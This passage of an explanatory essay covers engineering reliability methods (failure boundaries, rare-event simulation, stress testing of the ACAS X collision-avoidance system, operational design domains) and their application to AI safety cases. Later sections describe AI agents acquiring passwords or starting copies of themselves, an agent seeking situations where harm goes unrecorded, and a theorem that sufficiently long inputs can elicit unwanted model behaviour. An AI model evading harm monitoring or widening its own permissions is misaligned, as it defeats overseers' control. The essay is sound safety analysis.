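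The analyst measures each condition in standard deviations from its average and finds the point on the boundary nearest to average conditions. For bell curves, the nearest point is also the most probable. Here it is an inflow of 8.2, which is 2.0 standard deviations above average, and a pump capacity of 8.2, which is 1.5 below. The distance to it is

β = √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5,

and the estimated probability of failure is Φ(−β), or about 0.6% a year.

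The village is therefore most likely to flood when a fairly bad storm coincides with a worn pump. A pump in average condition would be overwhelmed only by a storm bringing 10 cubic metres of water a second, and that combination is only about a sixth as likely. Someone who tested a freshly serviced pump against bigger and bigger storms would miss the most likely cause of flooding.

The method is called "first-order" because it treats the boundary as flat near that point. In this example the boundary is flat, so the answer is exact. If the boundary instead surrounded average conditions at a distance of 2.5 in every direction, the true probability of failure would be 4.4% with two conditions and 79% with ten, but the method would still give 0.6%. The method can also find one dangerous region and miss another, so analysts usually check the answer by simulation.

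### Testing to failure

These methods all need a formula or simulator for g. A physical test works without one, and it reveals errors in the analysis as well as flaws in the materials. The two airliner wings that Boeing and Airbus broke each gave one point on the real boundary, for one pattern of loading. Such a test destroys the specimen, and engineers still have to choose which combination of conditions to increase.

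Software is easier to test this way because nobody has to build another copy. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes the procedure for AI systems: define the operational design domain, create tests that approach or go past its edges, and measure how performance degrades. For a driverless car, testers might thicken the fog in steps until the car misses pedestrians. The institute warns that testing the whole boundary is difficult and that results may not carry over to novel situations. Both problems get worse as the number of conditions grows.

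### Scenario discovery

Planners often have a simulator but no agreed probabilities to put into it. In 2010, Bryant and Lempert described a method for this situation that they called scenario discovery. *Scenario discovery*, an online guide from Uncertain Futures, lists applications in climate policy and water management.

Analysts can simulate the system under many combinations of conditions, spread across the whole plausible range, and mark the cases that end badly. An algorithm then searches for a simple "box", meaning a range for each of a few conditions, that contains most of the bad cases and few of the good ones. One common algorithm starts with a box containing all the cases and repeatedly trims a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of bad cases in the box.

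Suppose 100 of 1,000 simulated storms flood the village. The algorithm may report a box such as "lake above 1.8 metres and more than 60 mm of rain", which contains 90 storms, 72 of which cause floods. Its coverage is 72%, the share of all floods that fall inside it. Its density is 80%, the share of storms inside it that cause floods. A tighter box with 50 storms, 48 of which cause floods, has a density of 96% but a coverage of only 48%. The analyst has to choose between the boxes and then look at the floods outside the chosen one, which may have another cause.

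A council can understand a box with two conditions much more easily than a surface in ten dimensions, and people who disagree about future rainfall can still agree on what the box contains. But the box is less accurate, because its straight sides fit a slanting boundary badly. Its density also depends on how the analyst spread the simulated storms, so an 80% density does not mean an 80% chance of flooding in real storms of that kind.

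### Proving that no failure exists

Testers who find no failures may have missed them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts testing with formal verification, in which a computer uses a proof or an exhaustive check to show that a requirement holds in every state of a mathematical model. A completed proof rules out failure throughout the model, which no amount of sampling can do.

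Formal verification is hard for large systems because the number of states multiplies with each added condition, so analysts usually simplify the model or verify only part of it. A proof about a simplified model can miss failures caused by details the model leaves out. The method works best on small, critical pieces, such as the logic that decides when the gate may close.

### Combining hazard and fragility

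In the third step, analysts combine the fragility curve with the yearly frequency of each load. Suppose the floods that threaten a levee fall into three bands.

| Flood | Yearly frequency | Chance that the levee fails | Contribution per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1 in 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Very severe | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 3 in 10,000 |
| Extreme | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

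The total chance of failure is 5 in 10,000 a year, or about one failure in 2,000 years. The middle band contributes 60% of it. Extreme floods always break the levee, but they are so rare that they contribute no more than severe floods, which the levee nearly always withstands. Halving the chance of failure in the middle band would reduce the total by 1.5 in 10,000, whereas halving it for extreme floods would reduce the total by only 0.5 in 10,000 and would probably cost more.

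The frequencies have to refer to separate bands of flood size. Hazard studies usually report how often a flood reaches a given size or more, so the 1-in-100 figure would include the rarer floods too. An analyst who didn't subtract them would count some floods twice. If the frequencies here were of that kind, the correct total would be 4.6 in 10,000.

The ranking is also sensitive to the least certain number in the table, the frequency of extreme floods. If they were five times as frequent as estimated, they would contribute 5 in 10,000, the largest share. Even at the estimated frequency, they could account for the largest share of expected damage if an extreme flood destroyed ten times as much as a smaller one.

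### What a clean record can prove

It would be simpler to run the system for a long time and count the failures. If each test has a chance p of failure and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After 1,000 tests with no failures, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures.

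*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

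Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that analysts would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Injuries are more common, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

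A bigger fleet needs proportionally less time, so 2,500 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six months. But the result applies only if the cars and their surroundings stay the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post on a system-safety mailing list, accepts the RAND conclusion and says it assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its software every month would have to restart the count each time. In practice most of the old evidence is still relevant, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much. Strigini also limits the conclusion to cases where miles without an accident are the only evidence of safety.

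The tests also need to be independent. Driving around the same block 1,000 times in sunshine is much closer to one test than to 1,000, and it provides no evidence about how the car performs in fog.

### Making rare failures common

Simulated tests are cheaper than real ones, but estimating the probability of a rare failure still takes too many of them. If a run fails with probability p, plain random simulation needs about 100/p runs to estimate p with a standard error of 10% of p. Rubino and Tuffin (2009), in *Monte Carlo & Rare Events*, give this inefficiency as the reason for using two other approaches, importance sampling and splitting.

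If the village buys a bigger pump with an average capacity of 14 cubic metres a second, the distance β rises to 4.5 and the yearly chance of failure falls to about 3.4 in a million. A plain simulation would need about 29 million runs to estimate that chance.

Importance sampling makes failures frequent and then corrects for having done so. The analyst moves the centre of the simulated conditions to the most likely failure point, so that about half the runs end in a flood. Each flood then counts only in proportion to how rare it really is:

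weight = (real probability density of these conditions) / (density used in the simulation).

Near the most likely failure point, the weight is about 1 in 25,000. The average of the weights, counting runs that do not flood as zero, estimates the real probability. For this station, about 500 runs give the same 10% error as 29 million plain ones. OpenTURNS's *Importance Simulation*, part of a statistics package's manual, describes the aim as placing more of the simulated events in the failure region.

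According to *An Introduction to Rare Event Simulation and Importance Sampling*, an approximate location for the most likely failure may be enough, because random sampling also covers nearby points. Missing a whole region of failures is much more serious. Suppose floods caused by debris jamming the pump in a moderate storm are as likely as floods caused by a severe storm and a worn pump. Runs centred on severe storms and worn pumps will almost never include the debris floods, so the estimated probability of flooding will be half the true value, and its calculated error will still look small.

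Subset simulation, a form of splitting, turns one rare event into a series of fairly common ones, and the analyst does not need to know in advance where the failures are. The analyst runs 1,000 simulations and keeps the 100 that came closest to flooding. Small random changes to those 100 generate 900 more cases at least as bad as the mildest of them, and the analyst again keeps the worst 100. Each stage cuts the probability by a factor of ten, so six stages reach one in a million with about 5,500 runs. The standard error is at best about 23% of the estimate, and plain simulation would need roughly 18 million runs to match that.

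The gradual approach works only if getting closer to failure gives some warning. In a canal that fills slowly, the remaining freeboard shows how close each run came to overflowing. A program that works perfectly until its clock reaches a certain date gives no such warning, so the results of earlier runs can't guide the analyst's search.

These methods serve different purposes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates the tasks of finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. "Black-box" means that the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combine all three tasks. Their method fits a fast statistical model to the results of a slow simulator, uses that model to choose each new simulator run, and then estimates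 the probability of failure by importance sampling.

### Searching for collisions

Many systems fail after a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Lee and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing for this problem and tried it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

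The search program controls the simulator's random numbers, which determine how the pilots fly when they have no instruction to follow. Each sequence of steps gets a score, with a large reward for a near-collision and a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft miss each other. The score also includes the sum of the logarithms of each step's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the sequences that end in a near-collision, the most likely one scores highest. The program gradually concentrates on promising sequences while still trying others.

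The probability term matters because an analyst can nearly always invent an accident that no system could avoid. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment.

The program searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time on a laptop, plain random simulation found none. In one case, ACAS X issued an instruction to climb, but the simulated pilot took five seconds to respond. In that time the aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it.

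The program found 25 near-collisions in 100 encounters between three aircraft. In some of these, the systems coordinated in pairs and produced conflicting messages for every aircraft. All three aircraft received the same instruction and stayed at similar heights. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, which suggests the search found real weaknesses.

The 18 in 100 is not an accident rate, because the researchers started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to trouble and the program then looked for the worst plausible behaviour. For overall rates, they cite much larger ordinary simulations. In one set of 75 million encounters, the chance of a near-collision was about 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with the older system, TCAS.

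They also searched for cases where one system failed and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near-collisions that only ACAS X allowed and 39 that only TCAS allowed. A system that is safer on average can therefore be worse in particular situations, and comparing averages would not have shown the developers which ones. RTCA, the American body that sets standards for these systems, accepted ACAS X in 2018, based partly on this work.

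When the program finds no near-collision, either none is reachable or the search missed it, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell which. "Most likely" also applies only to the simulator, where the sensors had no noise and every pilot eventually obeyed. That is why Stanford's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* teaches how to build and check the model and specify the requirement before it covers any search method. *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), a textbook due in November, brings such methods from several fields into one framework.

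### Info-gap theory and its critics

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing need probabilities. Sometimes nobody can supply them, a situation planners call deep uncertainty. Info-gap decision theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is one proposed response. The analyst starts with a best estimate and a stated requirement, then asks how far reality could depart from the estimate, in any direction, before an option failed to meet the requirement. That distance is the option's robustness, and the analyst prefers the most robust option.

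Suppose a town must choose between two reservoir plans, and its best estimate of future rainfall is 600 mm a year. Plan A works if rainfall is between 400 and 800 mm, so its robustness, the largest error it can tolerate in either direction, is 200 mm. Plan B works between 450 and 1,500 mm, so its robustness is 150 mm. Info-gap theory favours plan A.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician in Melbourne, objects that info-gap theory is the wrong way to handle severe uncertainty. If the estimate of 600 mm may be badly wrong, a plan's performance near 600 mm is a poor guide to how well it will work. Plan B works over a range more than twice as wide, but info-gap theory doesn't count its success with rainfall above 800 mm. He also argues that the theory is a version of an old method, choosing the option with the best worst case, applied only to values near the estimate.

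Ben-Haim replies that info-gap theory, unlike ordinary worst-case analysis, doesn't require anyone to say how bad things could get. His defenders add that planners have to start from some estimate, and that giving plan B credit for coping with 1,500 mm of rain assumes that this much rain is plausible enough to matter.

Sniedovich's argument is stronger when the uncertainty is severe, because calculating robustness without probabilities doesn't make the central estimate more reliable. The measure is still useful when the estimate is roughly right and its errors are hard to describe, much as an ordinary safety margin is. A town could also repeat the calculation with estimates of 500, 700 and 1,000 mm. At 700 mm, plan A's robustness falls to 100 mm and plan B's rises to 250 mm. Planners should know before they choose that changing the estimate by only 100 mm reverses the recommendation.

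When more than one condition varies, the analyst must also decide how to compare changes in them. If 100 mm of rain counts as the same distance as a 10% rise in demand, one plan may be more robust than another, but a different scale could reverse that ranking. The first-order reliability method scales each condition by its standard deviation. Info-gap analysts can't do this because they assume the standard deviations are unknown.

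### Conditions that nobody listed

No method can search a dimension that is missing from the list. An analyst could simulate the drainage station a billion times with different rainfall, lake levels and pump wear without learning what happens when a loose barge hits the gate. TEPCO's tsunami simulations had the same weakness, because none of the 145 simulated tsunamis started opposite the plant.

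Analysts can try to lengthen their list of dangerous conditions by bringing in people who did not design the system, asking operators about odd events that caused no harm, and studying accidents at similar plants. They can also watch the real system at work. On a real road, they may see things that programmers did not put in a simulation, such as a mattress in the middle lane. This is a good reason to keep testing self-driving cars on public roads even though, as Kalra and Paddock show, the test miles alone cannot prove that the cars are safe enough.

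Analysts can also use a record of unexpected events to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while breaking codes in the Second World War. If a fleet of driverless cars has logged 500 unexpected stops, and 20 of the causes appear only once, the next such stop has about a 4% chance of having a new cause. The estimate does not identify the new causes or show how dangerous they are. It also requires a long log made under steady conditions, and meltdowns and levee breaches are too rare in any single system to provide one.

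## Can an AI system have a design basis?

The design basis for automated driving is the operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions in which a car should be able to drive. Without one, the operator of a driverless fleet could not call a stop "unexpected". Some researchers want to extend the ODD to AI systems that write text, review contracts or operate other software. Defining an ODD is easier for cars, because engineers can measure roads, weather and speed.

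### Roads, weather and speeds

A hypothetical operational design domain (ODD) might allow motorway driving in daylight at up to 85 km/h, on dry or wet roads, with visibility of at least 60 metres. Outside those conditions, the car has to hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe. Like the load limit on a ladder, the ODD describes the use its makers intend and doesn't measure what the car can actually do.

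*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the conditions and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the conditions limit one another. The ontology is usually harder to write. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one. To stop within 60 metres, it can travel at up to 86 km/h on the dry road but only 63 km/h on the wet one. The invented ODD allows 85 km/h on a wet road with 60 metres of visibility, and in those conditions the car cannot stop within the distance it can see.

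### A domain for general AI systems

A company trains a general-purpose model once, and other companies then use it for many different tasks. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can assess the risks of such a model without an operational design domain (ODD), because the model has too many possible uses. Evidence that a car drives safely on a highway in clear weather does not show that it can handle city streets or storms. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design under particular rules and have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles.

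Khlaaf's version of an operational design domain covers the application, the people involved, the points where harm or an attack can enter, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes might limit it to adult patients and notes in English, require a doctor to check each summary, and keep the model disconnected from the prescribing system. Before using the same model to answer patients' questions, the hospital would need a new risk assessment.

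This gives the hospital a checklist but not a failure envelope. Medicine and law are separate applications, not points on a scale, so a tester can't move gradually from one to the other to find where the system fails. Khlaaf also leaves the probability of harm to future research, since the design of a learning system specifies its learning process but doesn't determine what it learns. The checklist is still useful because it stops a supplier from presenting good results in one application as evidence about another.

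### Drawing the boundary from data

Experts normally write an operational design domain (ODD) by hand. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center instead derive one from records of past operation.

The obvious way to do this is to stretch a boundary around all the recorded conditions, like a rubber band around pins. Suppose a car has driven at up to 100 km/h in dry weather and at up to 30 km/h in rain of 10 mm an hour. The boundary also encloses 60 km/h in rain of 5 mm an hour, which nobody has tried.

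Their method places a small hill on each recorded point instead. The hill has a height of 1 at the point and falls away with distance. Hills are wider where records lie close together and narrower around isolated ones. For any new condition x, a program works out the height of every hill there (α₁, α₂ and so on) and combines them into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N).

The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, developers hold back some of the records and choose a value that excludes only a small share of them, such as 10%. If they also have examples of conditions that belong outside, the program narrows the nearest hills until those examples score low.

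Suppose a drone has flown in winds of 10 and 14 metres a second, and the hill centred on each speed is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A wind of 12 scores 0.61 on each hill, which gives a combined score of 0.85. A wind of 18 has a combined score of 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the wind of 12 is inside the ODD and the wind of 18 is outside.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental components of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system, using about 622,000 recorded states for the vertical component and 386,000 for the horizontal one. They knew the true ODD, so they could check the results on a million sample conditions. More than 99% of the conditions the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the 10% threshold, the method included only 59% of the true ODD's conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the records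 didn't cover large parts of it. In a separate test, they removed a region from the vertical data, and the rubber-band method wrongly accepted 55% of the points in that region, compared with 4% for the new method and 0.6% once the program had examples of points to exclude.

The errors were therefore mostly on the cautious side, but the method identifies conditions with plentiful data, which are not necessarily safe. If drivers in the records often follow too closely in fog, the method counts that as inside the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as one piece of evidence within a broader safety case. They have not tested the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change after development.

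### Claims that hold only inside an envelope

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims used in safety cases. (This is not the Lee group that searched for collisions in ACAS X.) An "envelope-constrained" claim is that a system is safe as long as it stays within a validated envelope, and that it moves to a safe state when a monitor detects that it has left. The system might halt, continue with reduced functions or hand over to a person.

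Suppose 1% of an AI system's tasks fall outside its envelope, and the system fails on 1 in 10 of those tasks and 1 in 10,000 of the others.

| Share of outside tasks that the monitor catches | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Half | 6 |
| 95% | 1.5 |

The monitor can therefore matter more than further improving the system's performance inside the envelope. But developers have to build it to recognise conditions they have few examples of. The claim also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is safe for a program that drafts letters, but not for one that controls a patient's breathing.

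### Nobody can write the full specification

A bridge designer knows that the bridge must stay up and must sway no more than a specified amount under a specified load and wind. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an online essay by a physicist who now works on AI safety, asks what the equivalent specification would be for an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a complete specification in 1994, because the modern cloud computing business did not exist until he and his employees invented it. The physicist thinks such an AI would be valuable because it could invent things nobody had thought of, which is also why nobody could specify its work in advance.

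Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, point out that the developer of a general-purpose model does not know which products will use it, and so cannot list the hazards around it. They say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the software against its requirements. The accidents came from faulty requirements, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not deal with the failure of a single sensor. If the same holds for AI, mistakes do the most damage in setting requirements, which the developer cannot do fully without knowing the hazards.

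Engineers can make a lot of progress by specifying what must not happen. Khlaaf gives the example of a rule that a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force someone travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or turn at more than 2 m/s². Engineers can test this rule without knowing where the car is going. One reader of the essay made a similar point about STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, and another noted that AI companies already write long documents about how their models should behave. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through some representative applications in detail, while the company that builds each product analyses its particular hazards.

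The essay replies that a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of exact prohibitions, and that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably follow the spirit of even one. This is a strong objection to relying on a list of rules for an AI that runs a company. It is much weaker for a system with a narrow task and few permissions, because a short list can cover most of the harm it can do.

### The inputs have no natural scale

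A few numbers can describe a flood, but a language model, which generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, can receive any text as input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs only 100 fragments long.

The lack of order among an AI system's possible inputs is a bigger problem than their number. A levee that holds back 3 metres of water will normally hold back 2, so one test covers all lower levels. Sentences can't be ranked this way, and a small change in a prompt's wording can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. Nuclear engineers cover many possible events with a few worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, but Bloomfield and Rushby say it may be difficult to list enough such cases for AI.

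They also describe a way to avoid the list. Engineers can define a "viability domain", a region in which the system stays safe, using a few quantities measurable from outside. For example, a reactor's protection system monitors temperatures, pressures and flows instead of the details of the core. A simple separate program, called a guard, enforces the limits. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, pays a company's bills. If a guard blocks any payment above £500 and allows at most 20 a day, the agent can lose no more than £10,000 a day, whatever text anyone sends it.

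This kind of guard only works if the harm shows up in something easy to measure, such as money or deleted files. A guard for medical advice would have to interpret the text about as well as the model does, and might then make the same mistakes.

### The system changes after the test

An aircraft's certified software stays fixed until someone approves a change, but Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on a model that another company can update without notice. The product's owner may also add tools, connect new data or change the standing instructions, any of which can affect the model's behaviour. Users also find new things to do with the product.

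Suppose a system passes 3,000 independent tests. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The supplier then updates the model, and there is a 5% chance that the update has introduced a flaw that makes 10% of tasks fail. That possibility adds an expected 5 failures per 1,000 tasks, which is five times the upper bound from the original tests.

The owner doesn't have to repeat all 3,000 tests. A flaw that makes 10% of tasks fail would show up at least once in 30 tests about 96% of the time, so if the system passes 30 new tests, the expected failures from this flaw fall to about 0.2 per 1,000 tasks. The owner can also keep using the same version of the model until the next one has been tested. Lee and colleagues want safety cases to state which changes require new tests. No more than about 10% of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions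 after release.

Retesting helps only if the tests resemble real use. The essay compares current AI to a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track. Engineers can learn little from that result about how the car will behave at high speed in cold rain. For small updates to an existing product, the old and new conditions may be similar enough for retesting to help. But an AI that runs a company in a changed world would face conditions that nobody could reproduce in a safe test.

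### An agent can change its own surroundings

Unlike a driverless car, which cannot cause a storm, an AI agent may be able to change its own operating conditions. It might install software, obtain a password or start more copies of itself, and any of these could take it outside the conditions its developers tested. Its capacity and load are then no longer independent, because a more capable agent can also get itself into more demanding situations.

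An agent may also interfere with the measurements. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the record of harm is accurate except in some situations that are hard to reach. An agent could try to reach one of those situations so that harm goes unrecorded.

Developers can make an AI agent's permissions part of the design basis. Lee and colleagues call the resulting claims "capability-limited." Such a claim might state that the agent can use only approved tools in an isolated environment, or that it cannot connect to the internet. They distinguish external limits set by engineers from a model's trained tendency to refuse. External limits are the better basis for a claim here, provided that the agent cannot alter the mechanism that enforces them.

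Another of the essay's readers suggested using many AI systems to check each other, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. But copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots, which exposes them to common-cause failure. They should probably get no more credit as backups than identical pumps do in a nuclear station.

Restricting permissions also makes an agent less useful, so owners have a reason to loosen the limits. An AI that ran a company alone for years would need many of the permissions that a cautious developer would withhold. This approach therefore gives a workable design basis to a confined agent, but not to one meant to act freely.

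### An attacker looks for the weakest point

Suppose a building has 20 doors. Nineteen of them each stop 99% of intruders, and the other stops only half. A burglar who picks a door at random gets in about 3.5% of the time, but one who knows which door is weak gets in 50% of the time. Making the 19 good doors perfect would lower the random burglar's success rate to 2.5% but leave the informed burglar's unchanged.

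Return periods make sense for storms because a storm's strength doesn't depend on the defences built against it. Attackers adapt to defences, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt on an AI system has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Attackers have limited money, skill and time, however, so security engineers can base a design on the attacker's capabilities instead of trying to list every attack. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has done this since 1979. Its glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines the term as a description of the type, composition and capabilities of the adversary that a security system must protect against. According to the NRC, operators must be able to defend against this adversary "with high assurance".

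The regulator revises the description as its view of the danger changes. According to the Congressional Research Service (2012), the 2007 revision assumed that attackers could work in several teams and enter at several points. At least once every three years, a mock force tries to get into each nuclear power plant and simulate damage to a set of essential safety equipment. This test is more like breaking an airliner's wing than calculating its strength, because the mock attackers can look for weaknesses the designers missed.

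Choosing which adversary to design against is still a matter of judgement. NRC's *Threat Assessment* says that staff follow intelligence about potential attackers and that most of their analysis is not public, so outsiders can hardly check whether the assumed threat is severe enough. Like any design basis, the assumed threat also excludes some attacks. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the revised rule covered attacks by land, water and internet but not by air.

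### Security levels for model weights

A model's weights are the learned numbers that encode what it can do. Someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, applies the same approach to this theft. It identifies 38 distinct attack methods, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and then defines five security levels.

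The levels amount to a scale of design-basis threats. According to *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, a system at level 1 can withstand only amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the developer a priority target.

One weak point is enough for the system to fail, as with a long line of levees. If each of the 38 routes independently had a 1% chance of letting an attacker through, an attacker who tried them all would have a 32% chance of success.

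In 2026, level 5 was still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in March and updated in June, lists 43 security controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because they take years to plan. It describes level 5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" such states' top-priority operations, a much weaker promise than "high assurance". A realistic mock attack would also be hard to arrange because the testers would need abilities close to those of a major intelligence agency.

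Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level and warns that AI will make less well-resourced attackers more dangerous. If it does, a defence built to stop a criminal gang could become inadequate without anyone changing it, as a seawall can when the sea rises.

Companies also need to protect the know-how behind their models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to attack it and defines five security levels similar to those for weights. This know-how is harder to contain than weights because people remember it and can reveal some of it in a short conversation. Both sets of levels deal with theft, so a company could protect its weights perfectly and still have a model that gives harmful answers to ordinary customers.

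### Can some input always trigger an unwanted behaviour?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about such answers. It says, roughly, that if a language model can produce a behaviour at all, some input will bring it out. The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The model's output is a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, and the bad part's share is above zero.
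- The two parts are distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence typical of the bad part gives, on average, at least a certain amount of evidence about which part it came from.
- The model's weights do not change during use, and the input can be as long as necessary.

Under these conditions, some input makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad part would alone. Training that reduces the bad part's share means that this input must be longer, but does not rule it out. If each sentence of input doubled the odds in favour of the bad part, about 20 sentences would offset an initial share of one in a million, and 30 would offset one in a billion. An attacker would therefore need only ten more sentences to offset a thousandfold reduction in the bad part's share.

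Any model's output can be divided into a better and a worse part, so the first condition is easy to meet unless training removes the behaviour completely. The second condition is more doubtful, because a particular harmful behaviour may not form a distinct enough part. Wolf and colleagues report experiments on Meta's LLaMA models that support some of their assumptions and results, but these do not show that the conditions hold for every model and behaviour.

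The theorem is about a model, and a product usually contains more than a model. A company can limit the length of inputs, check answers with a separate program or suspend a customer who keeps probing. None of these measures is perfect, but the theorem does not show that they must fail. The theorem is still a good reason for developers not to rely on training alone.

### A bound that depends on the list of theories

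Bengio and colleagues study one possible guard, a program that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The program uses data to rate the plausibility of many theories of how the world works.

| Theory | Plausibility | Probability of harm | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

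The last column adds up to 0.77%, the average probability of harm. A guard that blocked actions above 1% would allow this one, even though C might be true. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory with the largest figure in the last column and use its probability of harm. Here that theory is C, so the guard uses a 50% probability of harm and blocks the action. If more data lowered C's plausibility to 0.01% and B's to 0.99%, A would have the largest figure and the guard would allow the action.

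They prove that, with enough observations, the probability chosen in this way is at least as high as the true one. The proof assumes that the observations are independent samples from one unchanging process. It also assumes that the true theory is on the list, with a starting plausibility above zero, and that the list is countable, meaning its entries can be numbered even if it never ends. The theorem does not establish how many observations are enough. A second version does not assume independence and uses the worst prediction from a set of plausible theories, but its bound holds only with a chosen probability.

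Now suppose the true theory is D, which gives an 80% chance of harm and which nobody put on the list. The guarantee no longer applies. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online critique, argues that checking for this gap means showing that the system's picture of the world is good enough, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

That last point is slightly too strong. Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory isn't on the list, the data will favour the listed theories whose predictions come closest to the true theory's. But a theory can predict ordinary days very well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

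## What do measurements show about where AI systems fail?

Theorems about AI systems show what could go wrong under stated assumptions, but researchers have to measure a particular system to learn how often it fails and under what load. In the best-known measurements, the load is task length.

### Success against task length

METR, a research group, publishes "time horizons" for AI models. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then gives each task to an AI model several times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures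 how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since models are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length, which amounts to

P(success at length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. METR does not call this a fragility curve, but subtracting it from 1 gives something very similar, with task length as the load and h as the median capacity. The likeness is imperfect. Extra water really does push a wall over, whereas the hours a task takes a person only tend to go along with whatever makes it hard for a model.

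On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of online notes, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Two points determine this kind of curve, which relates success rate to task length, so anyone can extend it to higher success rates.

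| Model | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success, by extending the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
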